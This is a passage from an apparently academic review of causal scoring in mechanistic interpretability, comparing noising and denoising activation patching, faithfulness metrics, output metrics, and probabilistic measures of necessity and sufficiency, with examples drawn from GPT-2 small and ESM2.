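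Denoising a whole head or MLP layer is less exposed to this objection, because the component produced the inserted activation itself on another prompt. Combining that activation with a corrupted background may still create a state unlike any in a normal run. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, therefore list "pathway exclusivity", the absence of newly activated parallel circuits, among the assumptions behind all activation patching. For learned features, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends controls such as naturally occurring replacement values and random edits of the same size. It adds that a feature can remain useful for controlling a model even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

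### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Claims about sufficiency are also hard to compare because researchers use the word for three different results.

- **Restoration:** giving one component its clean value brings back the behaviour in a corrupted run. This is what Heimersheim and Nanda mean by "sufficient", and what the denoising effect measures.
- **Isolation:** a circuit keeps the behaviour when researchers disable everything else. Faithfulness measures this.
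- **Influence:** an intervention is enough to shift the model's output.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the last meaning in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They treat a patch as evidence of sufficiency if it changes the model's average output. Their example uses head 9.6, one of the name movers. The clean prompt is "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", whose correct completion is "John", and the corrupted prompt swaps the names. They insert the head's value from the corrupted run into the clean run and check whether the output moves from "John" towards "Mary". If it does, they conclude that the head contributes to the behaviour, but not that it is necessary, because other paths may exist.

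Heimersheim and Nanda call the same experiment noising, and they take a drop in the right answer to show that the head's clean value was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues count the same result as evidence of sufficiency, but they also endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to use denoising to test for sufficiency and noising to test for necessity, so both usages appear in their paper.

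Joshi and colleagues reserve "necessity" for a stronger claim about a particular prompt, that the output would have been different if the component had been ablated. They require such a claim to specify what is held fixed, which is easier for a neural network than for most systems. With fixed weights and no randomness, a researcher can rerun the same prompt, changing only whether the component is ablated, and observe the output. The researcher must still decide whether to let backup heads respond, and the result can depend on that decision.

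Influence alone doesn't justify ranking one component above another, because almost any component can shift the output if the researcher inserts an unusual enough value, including one that simply damages the model. Restoration is a stricter test because the output has to move towards a particular answer.

Isolating a circuit and restoring it can give different results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares giving a circuit its clean values in a corrupted run with giving everything else its corrupted values in a clean run. If the circuit is complete, both tests should produce the original behaviour. But in the first test, the clean signal can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it. Disabling all other connections confines the signal to the circuit.

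### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The circuit for indirect object identification keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference only under one test. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages from prompts about three unrelated people. They also ablated heads inside the circuit at token positions where they had assigned those heads no role. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other ways.

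Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. When the ablations also took account of the token positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This version best represents the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who had proposed specific connections at specific positions. Ablating with random resamples instead of means lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position.

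The faithfulness score also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Suppose the full model has differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a faithfulness of 89%, while averaging the separate scores of 75% and 200% gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while failing to match it on many prompts.

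Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct ablation, which makes these differences matter more. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection gives an attention head information about the characters' positions, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but it can be left out under resampling from another input, which leaves the information unchanged.

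An earlier study tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model. The methods used or approximated resampling, but the study judged them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they seemed to fail. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and compared all three with the circuit that resampling requires. All three then recovered it perfectly.

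The choice of ablation thus partly determines what the circuit has to explain. For indirect object identification, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between names. The 87% score is valid for the choice between names, but researchers should not compare it with a score from a different ablation as though both measured the same property. Li and Janson's optimal ablation gives a principled way to choose the replacement value, but it leaves open whether to ablate heads or connections and at which positions.

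More recent work on ESM2-8M shows how much the choice of positions can matter. When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components only at the position of the missing amino acid, the smallest circuit that preserved the prediction consisted mainly of two attention heads, one in layer 1 and one in layer 6. The early head alone gave methionine in 50% of cases and the late head alone in 5%, but together they gave it in 100%. The late head depends on the early one to help locate the right information.

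When Jedryszek and Crook zeroed components at every position, the most common minimal circuit consisted of the attention in layer 6 and the MLPs in layers 1, 2 and 4. In the narrower test, the full model had still processed the marker at the beginning of the sequence, so the early MLPs ran at that position without being counted in the circuit. This is one prediction in one small model, but Jedryszek and Crook can explain exactly why the circuit changed.

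Such results have not yet led to a common reporting standard. Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and judged that five used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify it. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the audit does not show how common the practice is. They argue that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour without being the mechanism that normally causes it.

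A circuit can also have a high faithfulness score and still make errors on prompts outside the set used to measure it. The isolated methionine circuit predicted methionine at the start of a protein more strongly than the full model did, but it also predicted methionine for 41% of gaps inside the protein, compared with 0% for the full model. Isolating the circuit had removed the competing components that normally outweigh it inside the protein, and this problem could not be detected using only prompts with the gap at the start.

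## Scoring a component by how far it raises the probability of the output

Researchers can also score a component by how much more probable the output is with it than without it. Philosophers, psychologists and epidemiologists developed most of these measures to study causes that make an effect more likely without guaranteeing it, as smoking does with lung cancer.

### Where the probabilities come from

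A trained network is deterministic, so the same prompt always gives the same logits, but a component can still raise a probability in two senses. On a single prompt, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and an attention head might raise the probability of "Mary" from 30% to 90%. Researchers can also count how many prompts lead the network to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. If this happens on 900 of 1,000 prompts, but on only 300 when they ablate the head, the head raises the frequency of right answers from 0.3 to 0.9.

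The probability a model assigns to an output can differ widely from the share of prompts on which it prefers that output. A model that gives the right name 60% and the wrong name 40% on every prompt prefers the right name on 100% of prompts. *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength* (Sprenger, 2017) allows a probability to be either a frequency or a degree of belief, so the same formulas apply to both, but researchers need to state which one they are using.

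Researchers who score a component this way also need to state whether they observed the probability or intervened to get it. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) uses this as an example of a spurious correlation. Similarly, suppose two heads in a network both respond when a name repeats, but only one of them affects the output. Across many prompts, the activity of either head predicts the answer equally well, and only overwriting their activations reveals which one matters. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusals. Being able to predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request does not show that the layer computes the refusal.

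Some definitions of necessity and sufficiency use only conditional probabilities. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines the probability that a factor is sufficient as the share of cases with the factor that also have the outcome, and the probability that it is necessary as the share of cases with the outcome that also have the factor. These correspond to the precision and recall, respectively, of a classifier that predicts the outcome from the factor.

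Recall depends on how common the factor is. Suppose the outcome occurs in 90% of cases with the factor and 30% of cases without it. If half of cases have the factor, its necessity on this definition is 75%. If only a tenth have it, its necessity is 25%, although its effect is the same. When scoring a component, it is better to set its value by intervention on every prompt. Below, *p* is the probability of the output when the component has its clean value, and *q* is the probability when it has the replacement value.

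### Direct logit attribution

One popular score needs no intervention. Since the residual stream is a sum, researchers can split the final logit difference into one term for each component:

logit difference = *w* · *e* + *w* · *c*₁ + *w* · *c*₂ + …

Here *e* is the original token vector at the final position, and *c*ᵢ is what component *i* added there. The vector *w* is the output vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", which gives the direction in the stream that separates the two answers. The term *w* · *c*ᵢ is the component's direct logit attribution. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two names' probabilities, so this term also measures a contribution to their relative probability.

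The shares always add up to 100% if the researcher holds the final rescaling step at the value it had on that run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5, of which the name movers contribute 4.5, the negative name movers −1.5 and everything else 0.5. The shares are then 129%, −43% and 14%. A single run scores every component, and because the researcher doesn't alter any of them, later components have no change to compensate for. This is therefore the right score for finding which heads wrote the answer into the residual stream.

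This score does not show what would happen if the component were removed. A duplicate token head may have an attribution near zero even if the model depends on it, because its signal reaches the output only through later heads. The score implicitly compares each component with one that adds nothing, so a component gets credit even for output that is the same on every input, as under zero ablation. The components' shares would sum to 100% even in a network with random weights, so that total is no evidence that the shares are correct.

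Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) compared attributions with ablations in a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. They projected each head's output onto the direction separating "injection" from "benign". They also weighted this projection by the head's share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the total. They then ablated the six dominant heads under each method and tested the classifier on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks.

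Accuracy fell from about 95% by less than one percentage point in every case, which the researchers attribute to redundancy and compensation. The attributions also did not always predict which answers the ablations would harm. When the researchers chose heads by the projection on benign prompts that the model had classified correctly, the ablated classifier missed 273 more attacks but got 47 more benign prompts right. This does not contradict the attributions, because some of the same heads dominated on both kinds of prompt. Bouger and colleagues add that the projection is less reliable for early layers, which represent information differently from the final layer.

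### Measures of causal strength

Given *p* and *q*, there are several ways to combine them into one number. Fitelson and Hitchcock surveyed the proposals in *Probabilistic Measures of Causal Strength* (2011). Three of them matter most here:

- **The difference**, *p* − *q*, is the number of percentage points that the cause adds.
- **The ratio**, *p*/*q*, is the factor by which the cause multiplies the probability.
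- **Causal power**, (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*), comes from the psychologist Patricia Cheng. Other causes already produce the effect in a share *q* of cases, so only the remaining 1 − *q* give the cause a chance to make a difference. Causal power is the share of those cases in which it does.

Sprenger argues that *p* − *q* is the best default for anyone who thinks of a cause as something that makes a difference. One argument concerns mutually exclusive outcomes. If a head raises the probability of "Mary" by 20 points and of "her" by 10, it raises the probability of one or the other by 30. Sprenger proves that, among measures that compare the effect's probability under two values of the cause, only differences behave correctly when such outcomes are combined.

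His objection to the ratio is that it gives a cause credit for effects it has nothing to do with. Suppose a painkiller raises the chance that a headache goes away from 40% to 80%, while a patient's cholesterol falls in 10% of cases with or without the drug. The chance of both happening rises from 4% to 8%. The ratio is 2 for the headache alone and for the two together, which could mislead a doctor into prescribing the drug for both. The difference is 40 percentage points for the headache alone but only 4 for the two together.

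Another argument for scoring by the difference in probability is that differences multiply along a chain. If a head raises the probability of an intermediate signal by 80 percentage points, and that signal raises the probability of the answer by 50 points, the head raises the probability of the answer by 40 points. This holds only if the signal is the only route from the head to the answer, which is rare in a transformer because every later component reads from the same residual stream. The argument is therefore weaker for components than for a drug with one mode of action.

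The survey also includes a measure by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, which compares *p* with the overall probability of the effect instead of with *q*. Sprenger objects that this makes the result depend on how many patients the experimenters assign to the treatment group. Resample ablation has a similar problem, because the score depends on which prompts are in the pool. If half of them would give a head its clean value, resampling measures only half of *p* − *q*.

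Finally, one could use *p* alone, the probability of the output given the cause. Sprenger compares this with *p* − *q* in a case where an assassin poisons the king's wine and a reliable backup assassin will shoot the king if he does not drink it. By *p* alone the poison is a strong cause of the king's death, but by *p* − *q* it is a very weak one, because the king would have died anyway. Sprenger thinks the first result is right about sufficiency but not about causal strength. Similarly, a name mover with a perfect backup would score high on *p* but low on *p* − *q*.

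### Pearl's three probabilities

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, proposed separate probabilities for necessity and sufficiency. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define them for events in general. Applied to a component, with "right" and "wrong" as the possible outcomes on each prompt, they are:

- **Probability of necessity (PN):** of the prompts that the model gets right with the component, the share it would get wrong without it.
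- **Probability of sufficiency (PS):** of the prompts that the model gets wrong without the component, the share it would get right with it.
- **Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):** of all prompts, the share that the model gets right with the component and wrong without it.

Knowing *p* and *q* is not enough to calculate these. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) repeats Pearl's point that the first two can in general only be narrowed to a range. The reason is that a component can help on some prompts and harm on others, while *p* − *q* gives only the net result:

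*p* − *q* = (share of prompts helped) − (share of prompts harmed)

Tian and Pearl show that two assumptions together solve the problem. Exogeneity means that nothing influences both the presence of the cause and the effect. A researcher who sets the component's value on every prompt satisfies it automatically. Monotonicity means that the cause never prevents the effect, so the component harms no prompts. The share of prompts helped is then simply *p* − *q*, and

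PN = (*p* − *q*)/*p*

PS = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

PNS = *p* − *q*

PNS is therefore the difference that Sprenger favours, and PS is Cheng's causal power. PN equals 1 − *q*/*p*, so it ranks causes in the same order as the ratio. PN is also the quantity at issue in lawsuits over toxic exposure, where courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. More than doubling the risk corresponds to a PN above 0.5, or "more probable than not".

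These measures can rank two components in opposite orders:

| | *p* | *q* | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Component B | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Two components, A and B, are each tested on 1,000 prompts. The model gets 300 right without A and 900 with it, so adding A corrects 600 of the 700 failures and is responsible for 600 of the 900 successes. The model gets 50 right without B and 500 with it, so adding B corrects only 450 of the 950 failures but is responsible for 450 of the 500 successes. B should rank higher for someone asking whether a success was due to the component, and A for someone asking whether adding the component would turn a failure into a success.

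### When the three measures agree

This reversal cannot occur within a single noising experiment, as long as no component harms any prompts. Noising starts from the clean run, which is the same for every component, so all components share *p* and differ only in *q*. PN, PS and PNS all fall as *q* rises. If *p* is 0.9, a component with *q* = 0.3 has a PN of 0.67, a PS of 0.86 and a PNS of 0.60, while one with *q* = 0.6 has a PN of 0.33, a PS of 0.75 and a PNS of 0.30.

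In denoising, all components have the same *q*, since they start from the same corrupted run, and all three measures rise with *p*. If *q* is 0.05, a component with *p* = 0.5 scores 0.90, 0.47 and 0.45, while one with *p* = 0.2 scores 0.75, 0.16 and 0.15. The measures could rank components A and B differently only because the two differed in both *p* and *q*, as components from two models or two tasks might. Within one experiment, the choice of formula changes the size of the scores but not their order. Nor can that choice reconcile noising with denoising, because their disagreement comes from the background.

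There are two exceptions where a measure gives no ranking. If *p* is 1, PS is 1 for every component that makes any difference. This happens whenever researchers keep only the prompts that the intact model gets right, because restoring a component recovers the intact model and so corrects every failure. If the corrupted run never gives the right answer, *q* is 0 and PN is 1 for every component that restores any right answers.

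### Counting both outcomes on the same prompt

Tian and Pearl note that the joint event behind PNS "can never be observed". A patient either takes a drug or does not, so nobody can see both outcomes for the same patient. This is why epidemiologists need monotonicity. Without it, randomised trials with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3 show only that PNS is between 0.6 and 0.7. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, PNS could be anywhere from 0, where the drug does nothing, to 0.5, where it cures half the patients and harms the other half.

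Researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt, so they can count how many prompts a component helps and how many it harms without assuming monotonicity. But so far, people have mostly used such probabilities to explain predictions by a model's inputs. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (2026) reviews earlier methods, which mainly score features, tokens, parts of graphs and similar inputs.

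Counting prompts can also reveal disagreements between the measures that are hard to see from the formulas. Suppose the intact model gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right. Ablating one head breaks 480 of these answers and corrects 80 others, leaving 500 right. Ablating a second head breaks 500 and corrects none, leaving 400 right. The second head has the higher PNS, 0.50 against 0.48. But the first has the higher PS, because restoring it corrects 480 of the 500 failures in its ablated run (0.96), while restoring the second corrects 500 of 600 (0.83). Since *p* is the same for both heads, all three measures would rank them the same way if neither head caused any errors.

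Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, calling claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their concern is justified if the claim is about a concept, such as what the model would have done had it not represented the request as harmful, because a researcher may not know which change to the activations corresponds to that concept. If the claim is only about setting a specified component to a specified value, a researcher can check it with the second run.

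The counts require a definite outcome on each prompt, such as which name has the higher logit. If the model samples its answer, it might answer "Mary" to a prompt 90% of the time with a head and 30% without it. Whether removing the head would have changed the name on a given draw depends on how the sampling procedure uses its random numbers, which has nothing to do with the head.

### Components that lower the probability

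An old objection to this approach is that some causes make their effects less probable. *Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) discusses a standard example, contraceptive pills. The pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. A woman who takes them may therefore have a lower overall risk of clots, even though the pill would be the cause if she developed one. Hitchcock uses a range of examples to cast doubt on the idea that there is always an objective fact about whether one event is causally connected to another.

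Weinberger replies in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that causes never had to raise the probability of their effects. He argues that earlier philosophers imposed this requirement because they lacked an adequate theory of confounding, and so of how causal claims relate to probabilities. In more recent theories, a causal graph shows only what depends on what, and researchers use data to determine whether a cause raises or lowers the probability of its effect. A score for components can also cover both cases by allowing negative values, but effects in opposite directions can still cancel. If an attention head raises the output's probability through one path and lowers it through another, its total score can be zero although both effects are real, and researchers have to measure the paths separately to find them.

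The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are the clearest examples of components that lower the probability of the right answer. One proposed explanation for them is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a word from the prompt when earlier layers already predict it. This would explain why the negative name movers did less harm after Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, since that left less support for "Mary" to suppress.

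Head 10.7's switch to favouring the right answer in that experiment is a problem for the philosopher Ellery Eells's strict definition of a cause. As Hitchcock explains, Eells requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every background context, and a negative cause to lower it in every one. Head 10.7 does neither, so any claim that it is a negative component has to specify the background context.

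Some measures also handle negative components poorly. Raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.9 and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.3 are equal and opposite changes, which *p* − *q* scores as 0.6 and −0.6, but Cheng's formula gives 0.86 and −6. Sprenger describes a version with a different denominator for preventive causes, which changes the −6 to −0.67. Pearl's PNS counts only the prompts that a component helps, so a purely negative component scores zero unless researchers also report the prompts it harms.

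A negative score may not be specific to the behaviour either. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) ranked 1,600 heads by how much of a model's preference for its decision disappeared under mean ablation. At points in the text where there was nothing to decide, a standard statistical test still classified 309 heads as positive and 282 as negative. The study therefore discounts heads that matter everywhere before ranking the rest.

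### Choosing the output metric

The same choice between measures arises when researchers decide what to record at the output. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, and a head adds 2 to the logit difference. The head's score depends on where the logit difference was without it:

| Logit difference without and with the head | Probability of "Mary" | *p* − *q* | *p*/*q* | (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) |
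|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | 0.2% to 1.8% | 0.016 | 7.3 | 0.016 |
| −1 to 1 | 27% to 73% | 0.46 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 4 to 6 | 98.2% to 99.8% | 0.016 | 1.02 | 0.86 |

The difference in probability gives most credit to a head that acts when the model is undecided. The ratio favours a head that acts when the right answer is improbable, and causal power favours one that removes the last doubts. A researcher who records the log-probability of the right answer is using the ratio, since the change in log-probability is log(*p*/*q*). The change in the logit difference adds a term for the wrong answer:

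change in logit difference = log(*p*/*q*) + log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The second term is another measure in Sprenger's list, proposed by the statistician I. J. Good. It ranks causes in the same order as Cheng's measure. The two terms offset each other, so the head's score is 2 in every row.

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that the choice between probability and logit difference can determine which heads researchers find. They restored the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time in prompts where "Mary" replaced the second "John", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both negative name movers with logit difference but missed head 11.10 with probability. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Detection required a drop of 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered it by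 0.022. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" started at 0.0005, and they could detect both negative heads with logit difference but neither with probability.

Noising has the same problem when the probability of the right answer is close to 1. Ablating a negative component raises that probability, but if it is already 99%, it can rise by at most one percentage point.

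The metric also affects where facts seem to be stored. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers five at a time at each token of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the total effect at its middle tokens. With matched corrupted prompts, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. With random noise as the corruption, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which position mattered more depended on the metric. Causal tracing had used probability and random noise, which makes its emphasis on the last subject token less secure.

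Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda later agreed, and suggested computing several metrics and investigating any disagreement between them. Log-probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer is the model's top choice. With accuracy, all the credit can go to whichever component pushes the answer over the threshold. KL divergence measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean one. Changes in either direction count against a circuit, so leaving out the negative components cannot make it look better, but changes that have nothing to do with the task count too.

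This advice conflicts with Sprenger's arguments for *p* − *q*, which suit people who care about how often an outcome occurs, such as a doctor choosing a drug or a developer who wants to know how often a model's answers would change. But interpretability researchers usually want to know what a component does inside the model, and components act by adding to logits.

Choosing probability over logit difference can reverse a ranking even when every component shares the same clean run, because scores are averaged over prompts. Suppose the clean logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. Ablating head A lowers the 6 to 3 and doesn't affect the second prompt. Ablating head B lowers the 0.5 to −1, which changes the model's answer, and doesn't affect the first prompt. Head A has twice the average effect on the logit difference, 1.5 against 0.75. But if there are only two possible answers,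 ablating head A lowers the average probability of the right one by about 2 percentage points, while ablating head B lowers it by about 18.

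## The case that the scores measure one thing

The noising effect records a loss and the denoising effect a recovery, so they can look like answers to two unrelated questions. Their formulas suggest otherwise. Each takes the output with the component at its clean value and subtracts the output with the component at its corrupted value. For any background *b*,

effect in *b* = *f*(*b*, clean) − *f*(*b*, corrupted)

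The argument that the scores measure one thing is that both measure the difference the component makes, just under different conditions. The noising effect is that difference in a clean background, and the denoising effect is that difference in a corrupted background.

### One comparison in two backgrounds

On Northcott's account of causal strength, a cause should have different strengths in different backgrounds. Northcott's example is striking a match, which is a strong cause of light only if there is enough oxygen in the air. The word "cause" means the same thing whether or not there is enough oxygen.

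In an example from *Degree of explanation* (Northcott, 2013), a plant doesn't grow at all without fertilizer, grows 2 inches with a bag of green fertilizer, 4 inches with a bag of blue, and 14 inches with both. The green fertilizer therefore adds 10 inches to a plant that has the blue and 2 inches to a plant that doesn't. If the fertilizers were components, 10 would be the noising effect of the green one and 2 its denoising effect. A gardener would conclude from these numbers that the green fertilizer works better in combination with the blue, not that the two numbers measure different things.

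Epidemiologists also treat the two effects as versions of one quantity. They study how an exposure affects an outcome through a mediator, as when a drug works by activating a protein. If the prompt is the exposure and the component is the mediator, the denoising effect is what *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the pure natural indirect effect, and the noising effect is the total natural indirect effect. Both measure how much the exposure changes the outcome through the mediator alone. The shared name can cause confusion, because Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising effect, but some interpretability researchers use the same phrase for the noising effect.

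Scores based on probability fit the same form. The difference *p* − *q* is an effect measured in probability, and the logarithm of *p*/*q* is an effect measured in log-probability. Direct logit attribution also fits, because it compares a component's actual output with an output of zero, in a background where nothing else can respond to the change. The three families of score then differ in three settings: the background, the replacement value and the unit of the output.

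Another argument for unity is that relabelling the prompts turns one score into the other. In one prompt John gives Mary the milk, and in the corrupted version Mary gives it to John. The model performs the same task on both, so either could be the clean prompt. If a researcher swaps the labels and measures "John" minus "Mary" instead of "Mary" minus "John", the noising effect comes from the same two runs that used to give the denoising effect, and it has the same value. If a dataset contains every pair of prompts in both orders, each head's average noising effect must therefore equal its average denoising effect.

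The swap is impossible when the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, because that prompt no longer contains the task. The clean and corrupted backgrounds then differ in kind, and the two scores can differ no matter how many prompts the researcher averages over.

### The interaction identity

The difference between the scores is itself something a researcher can measure. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives

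[*f*(clean, clean) − *f*(clean, corrupted)] − [*f*(corrupted, clean) − *f*(corrupted, corrupted)]

and removing the brackets gives

interaction = *f*(clean, clean) − *f*(clean, corrupted) − *f*(corrupted, clean) + *f*(corrupted, corrupted)

The interaction is the amount by which the component's effect changes when the background changes from corrupted to clean. The two scores are equal if and only if the interaction is zero. For the head whose four runs gave 3, 2.5, −1 and −3, the noising effect is 0.5, the denoising effect is 2 and the interaction is −1.5. For the green fertilizer, the interaction is 14 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 8 inches.

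The identity comes from epidemiology, where *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four terms as the "mediated interaction" in a scheme by Tyler VanderWeele. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove it for activation patching in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They illustrate it with head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Restoring the head in the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, while corrupting it in the clean run lowers the difference by only 0.294. The head looks almost nine times as important by the first score as by the second, and the interaction term, −2.281, accounts for the whole gap.

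The four runs also show how closely necessity and sufficiency are related. The whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs splits into two parts:

gap = [*f*(clean, clean) − *f*(clean, corrupted)] + [*f*(clean, corrupted) − *f*(corrupted, corrupted)]

The left bracket is the component's noising effect. The right bracket is the denoising effect of the rest of the network, which is how much the model regains when everything except the component becomes clean. The two effects add up to the whole gap. The head with a noising effect of 0.5 out of 6 is necessary for a twelfth of the behaviour, and the rest of the network is sufficient for the other eleven twelfths. Testing whether one part of a network is necessary therefore also tests whether everything else is sufficient.

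Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what makes the interaction large or small. If the output depends smoothly on the residual stream,

size of interaction ≤ (change in component) × (change in background) × (greatest curvature)

Here the changes are the distances between the clean and corrupted activations. The background is whatever bypasses the component, such as the other heads in its layer. Curvature measures how far the later layers' response differs from linear. If any of these three factors is zero, noising and denoising give the same score.

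The interaction is small when the prompts barely differ. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this explains why Vig and colleagues found almost no difference between the two effects in an earlier study of gender bias. The corrupted prompts in that study changed only one pronoun, from "she" to "he". Vig and colleagues assumed there was no interaction, which was a reasonable approximation for those prompts but would not have been for many others.

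A network in which contributions simply add also has no interaction. This is common in transformers that researchers compile from short programs to test circuit-finding methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that in 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and prompt pair. These compiled networks store each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so operations rarely combine what a component writes with anything else that changed. A method that ignores interactions could therefore pass a test on compiled networks and still fail on a trained model.

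Direct contributions to the logits also add once the researcher freezes the final rescaling step, so they do not interact either. Noising and denoising therefore always agree on this path, and the argument that the scores measure one thing holds there without qualification. The scores differ when later components respond to the head.

### AND, OR and additive circuits

Heimersheim and Nanda use logical gates to argue that noising and denoising are "not just symmetric mirrors of each other" and that neither result implies the other. Their argument is compatible with the identity. Suppose a circuit has two components, A and B, and the output is 1 if the behaviour occurs in full and 0 if it does not. When A is being scored, B is its background.

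| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B clean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only A clean | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising effect of A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Denoising effect of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of the two effects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An AND circuit needs both components, so losing either one destroys the behaviour, and when both are missing, restoring only one does nothing. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of this from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither works without the other, so adding just one to an untreated patient has no effect, while removing either from a treated patient would undo the whole cure.

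An OR circuit, like the two redundant heads that can each write "Mary", reverses the scores. In an additive circuit, each clean component gives half the behaviour, whichever background the researcher uses.

The average of the two scores is 0.5 in all three circuits, and in any circuit made of two interchangeable components, so averaging does not settle the disagreement between the scores. If one clean component alone gives an output of *s*, its noising effect is 1 − *s* and its denoising effect is *s*, so the average is 0.5 whatever *s* is. The average divides the behaviour equally between the two components and gives no information about how they work together. For a circuit of two components, it equals the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing credit among contributors.

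A researcher who reports the interaction next to the average loses nothing, because the original scores are easy to recover:

noising effect = average + interaction/2

denoising effect = average − interaction/2

The average and the interaction therefore express the same two numbers in another form. Any account that keeps only one number per component loses the distinction between AND and OR.

The interaction does not always affect the ranking. With only two components, noising and denoising rank them the same way, because the interaction is the same for both. Blue fertilizer has a noising effect of 12 inches and a denoising effect of 4, compared with 10 and 2 for green, so blue leads by 2 inches on either score. If every component had the same interaction with its background, each noising score would differ from its denoising score by the same amount, and the order would not change.

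Larger circuits can reverse the order. Suppose half of a behaviour requires both A and B, and the other half requires either C or D. The output is 1 when all four are clean and 0 when all four are corrupted.

| | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C or D | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Noising ranks A and B first, denoising ranks C and D first, and the average ranks all four equally. The scores still have a common form, and anyone who knows the interactions can convert one ranking into the other. But if only two of the four components can be kept, the two scores favour opposite pairs. Keeping either pair preserves half of the behaviour, though C or D alone would preserve just as much.

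### Northcott's explanatory strength

A measure that already contained both necessity and sufficiency would make a stronger case for unity. Northcott's explanatory strength seems to be one. It applies to an explanation of why one outcome occurred rather than another, which cites one value of a cause rather than another. A cause fully explains the outcome if it meets two conditions:

- given the cause's actual value, the actual outcome was certain to occur
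- given the cause's contrast value, the contrast outcome would have been certain to occur

Northcott measures how nearly a cause meets them by adding the two probabilities:

explanatory strength = pr(actual outcome, given actual cause and background) + pr(contrast outcome, given contrast cause and background)

The maximum score is 2, which means the cause accounts for the whole difference between the two outcomes. An irrelevant cause often scores 1. For example, the result of a tennis match does not explain why the water in a cup is liquid. The water would have been liquid whoever won, so the term for the actual outcome is 1 and the term for the contrast is 0.

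The term for the actual outcome resembles sufficiency, because it concerns whether the outcome occurs when the cause is present. The term for the contrast resembles necessity, because it concerns whether the alternative occurs instead when the cause is absent. If these terms corresponded to the denoising and noising effects, explanatory strength would be a principled way to combine the two effects in one number.

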